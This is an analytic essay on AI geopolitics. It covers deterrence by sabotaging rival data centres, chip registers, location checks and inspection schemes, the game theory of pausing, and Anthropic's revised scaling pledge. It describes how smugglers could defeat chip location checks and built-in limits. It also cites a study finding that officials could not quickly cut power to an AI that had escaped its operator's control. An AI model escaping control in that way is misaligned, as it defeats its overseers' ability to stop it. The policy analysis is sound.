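A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state attacks first, before its rival finishes its AI project. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM would be as reliable as nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim might not know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the saboteur's identity doesn't matter, because a state that expects to lose its project has less reason to start one.

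### Data centres that must stay vulnerable

MAIM works only if states can still get at each other's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja ask governments not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue SL5. Without SL5, rivals could see what a project was doing and disrupt it with software. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects resisted cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. That would be dangerously unstable, so on this view better computer security could make war more likely.

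One compromise would be to protect AI systems against criminals and terrorists but not against states. However, a state that can break in to sabotage a model can often copy it too, and wrecking the original data centre would not destroy the copy. Theft also weakens the motive for sabotage, because a state that can keep stealing its rival's models may never fall far enough behind to feel threatened. Delaney adds that China might still fall behind even with the same models, because it has fewer processors to run them on.

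Large data centres are easy to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), one site in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and drone debris damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. Cheap drones can therefore disrupt expensive computing, but an attack in the Gulf is weak evidence that China would dare to strike a data centre in Indiana.

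A state that expected such attacks could put its processors underground or spread a training run over many sites. Delaney thinks this would take so much time and money that rivals might catch up. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more doubtful about sabotage. It points out that even Stuxnet, the software that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Processors of different makes, run by different operators, would be hard to disable together. And if someone corrupts a model during training, its developers can go back to an earlier copy.

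### Objections to MAIM

MIRI also doubts that the threat would be large enough. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain from dominance, *C* the cost of its project, and *s* the chance that sabotage stops it. If the state risks only the project, the threat deters it when

(1 − *s*)*G* < *C*, or equivalently *s* > 1 − *C*/*G*.

If dominance is worth a hundred times what the project costs, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time to deter the project. MIRI expects sabotage only to delay projects. In the war games its essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. States could threaten more than the project itself, but this would raise the risk of war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes the related objection that a state loses about as much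 by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. The threat forces a rival to spend money on protection instead of research, and may steer it towards less dangerous methods. They also doubt that a state would carry on if it expected rivals to keep escalating. This is a reasonable case that sabotage can slow a race, but it is weaker than the claim that the threat would deter everyone from starting one.

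States also have to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American equivalents. A spy agency could also raise false alarms. Suppose it watches 20 projects, one of them dangerous. If it has a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous one and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others, it should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones. Just over half of its alarms would be false, and acting on a false alarm could start a war.

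Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. MIRI considers this circular, because states would need to threaten sabotage to get inspections, but without inspections they wouldn't know when to threaten it. Spying could start this process, but AI Frontiers points out that it would also show each side secrets worth stealing.

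The threshold for an attack is also unclear. MIRI thinks a recursion might happen too fast for rivals to respond, or so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give rivals months or years. They also argue that a vague threshold can deter, since nobody has tested exactly which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would provoke an American nuclear response. But bringing down a power grid is a single, obvious act. AIs' share of a company's research could rise from 20% to 100% in 16 months, by five percentage points a month, without any one month standing out.

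Escalation is the most serious danger. Jacob Stokes, a former US official, has suggested that cyberattacks on a rival's advanced AI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that he considers bombing the riskiest option. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, so that a small attack serves as a warning. The victim may not see it as one, especially if the targeted data centre also serves banks and the armed forces.

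Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. He then gives a 60% chance that China would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they suggest that a government shouldn't rely on MAIM alone.

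Other strategists would rather make countries harder to hurt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, whichever country leads in AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Neither approach depends on leaving data centres exposed.

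### Rules that inspectors can check

According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in early 1963 over how many on-site inspections a year a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they agreed on a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest for outsiders to detect. Governments that want rules for AI may also have to choose between limiting what is most dangerous and limiting what they can check.

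Verifying that a site follows a rule is easier in one respect than keeping model weights secret. The owner of the weights has to prevent every theft, but inspectors only have to detect cheating before the cheater gains much from it. An inspected site therefore doesn't have to be impregnable, though the rule determines how much tampering its chips must withstand.

The simplest rule is a *chip register*, a record of who owns every advanced AI chip, which inspectors check by visiting and counting the chips. Each chip needs an identity that is hard to copy, but no other protection against tampering by its owner. Suppose a dangerous training run would take 100,000 chips 100 days. Someone who had hidden 10,000 chips would need 1,000 days, so an annual count should reveal the shortage in time. But if better methods halved the computing needed every year, a run started two years later would take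 the same hidden chips only 250 days, and an annual count might come too late.

*Location checks* are meant to catch smuggling between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the key is within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

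The check shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. A smuggler who extracted the key, as WireTap did with a similar Intel key, could leave it on a cheap computer in Singapore. The chip therefore has to keep its key secret from its owner, unless inspectors visit often enough to confirm that the chip is still there. NVIDIA said in December 2025 that it had built location software of this kind, but customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably won't.

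*Limits built into chips* are harder to enforce. A chip might stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence, or be unable to connect to more than a certain number of others. Its owner can work on removing the limit for years, in private. If it costs $10 million to find a method and $500 to apply it to each chip, unlocking 100,000 chips costs $600 apiece, a small addition to the price of an AI chip. If inspectors cannot examine the chips afterwards, making tampering detectable is not enough, and the limit has to withstand any attack a state can mount.

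NVIDIA argued in 2025 that built-in kill switches would help hackers and hostile governments. The company wants to sell chips without restrictions, but its concern is reasonable, because a thief who stole the key that signs the chips' licences could unlock every chip or refuse to renew any licence.

*Inspection of data centres* offers the best chance that detection will be enough. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory. Owners would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check these against what a random sample of chips had saved. Shavit left several technical problems unsolved, and the scheme also needs a reliable register of chips, since a cheat could otherwise use chips unknown to inspectors.

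Sampling is good at detecting large violations. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and disables the recorder on 2,000 of them. If tampering leaves a visible trace, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the company alters only 20 chips, the chance is about 3%. Twenty chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but they might be enough to run a stolen one. Inspection is much better at preventing new training than at controlling copies of existing models.

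Inspectors can also be spies, so a site needs to show them what its chips are doing without exposing its models. Hendrycks and Khoja see promise in early work on location checks and AI-assisted inspections. AI Frontiers objects that the AI tools for verifying smaller or more scattered projects don't exist yet, and may arrive after those projects have become dangerous.

### Not building it yet

Some people conclude from this insecurity that nobody should build a system that would be disastrous in the wrong hands until someone can keep it out of them, because a model that doesn't exist can't be stolen. This argument is strongest for systems whose misuse couldn't be undone, and it applies even if the first owner has good intentions.

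MIRI wants governments to act well before AIs can do research by themselves, by limiting the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can see factories and large clusters more easily than they can judge how capable a model is. These limits would delay some of AI's benefits. Restraint may also require force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

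Governments may not be able to rely on letting companies build powerful systems and shutting down any that go wrong. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that American officials could not quickly and legally cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not know which machines it was running on, and in two recent cases backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If the company refused to cooperate, officials would probably have to go to court.

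The main objection to restraint is that it helps little if others carry on. Suppose two states can each wait or race. A state that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so these gains and losses average out to zero. Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs both states 200, an expected loss of 40. The payoffs to one state are:

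| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state waits | 0 | −50 |
| This state races | −30 | −40 |

Each state should wait if it is sure that the other will, and race if it expects the other to race. Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model, in which waiting doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the severity of the catastrophe has no effect on when a state goes ahead.

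If the loss from the disaster were only 20, each side would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side gains by defecting, although both would do better by cooperating. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks even this comparison may be too optimistic, because the competitors could lose control of events.

Restraint looks better if each racer adds to the danger. Suppose the disaster again counts as −200, but its chance is 10% when one state races and 20% when both do. A state whose rival races now gets −30 by waiting and −40 by racing, so it should wait even if the rival won't. Roussel (2026) argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. With the numbers in the table, countries would also need a way to check on each other.

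### Anthropic's changed pledge

AI companies face the same choice. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while less careful ones carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

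Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry and provides for outside review of its risk reports. But the company can change the policy at will, and the document lists four further revisions by 8 July. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

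The competitive argument against pausing is fairly good when rivals are about equal, because a thief who can't steal from one company can steal from another. It is weaker for a company in the lead. If the leader is six months ahead and can't protect its weights, a state that steals them gains those six months too. If the leader paused, thieves could steal only the second-best model, at least until a competitor caught up. A promise to pause if competitors do the same would reduce the competitive disadvantage, but the companies would need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

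### What each approach needs from attack and defence

| Approach | What attackers must be able or unable to do | What still needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | States must be able to find and cripple a rival's project, again and again if necessary | Weights, against criminals and terrorists |
| Verification | Cheats must be unable to hide large clusters or alter many chips unnoticed | Chip identities, signing keys and inspectors' instruments |
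| Restraint | States must be able to find and stop secret projects | Research methods and chip supplies that would make a secret project easier |

Better security would weaken deterrence, because states could no longer secretly disrupt a rival's project. It would make verification easier, since inspectors could rely more on keys and seals. It would also remove the main reason for restraint discussed here, though people who fear that AI will escape its owner's control would still want to wait.

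If attacks became much easier, states could sabotage more projects, but they could also steal more models. Inspectors would have trouble finding the few chips needed to run a stolen model, and a moratorium on new systems would come too late to stop the thief from using it.
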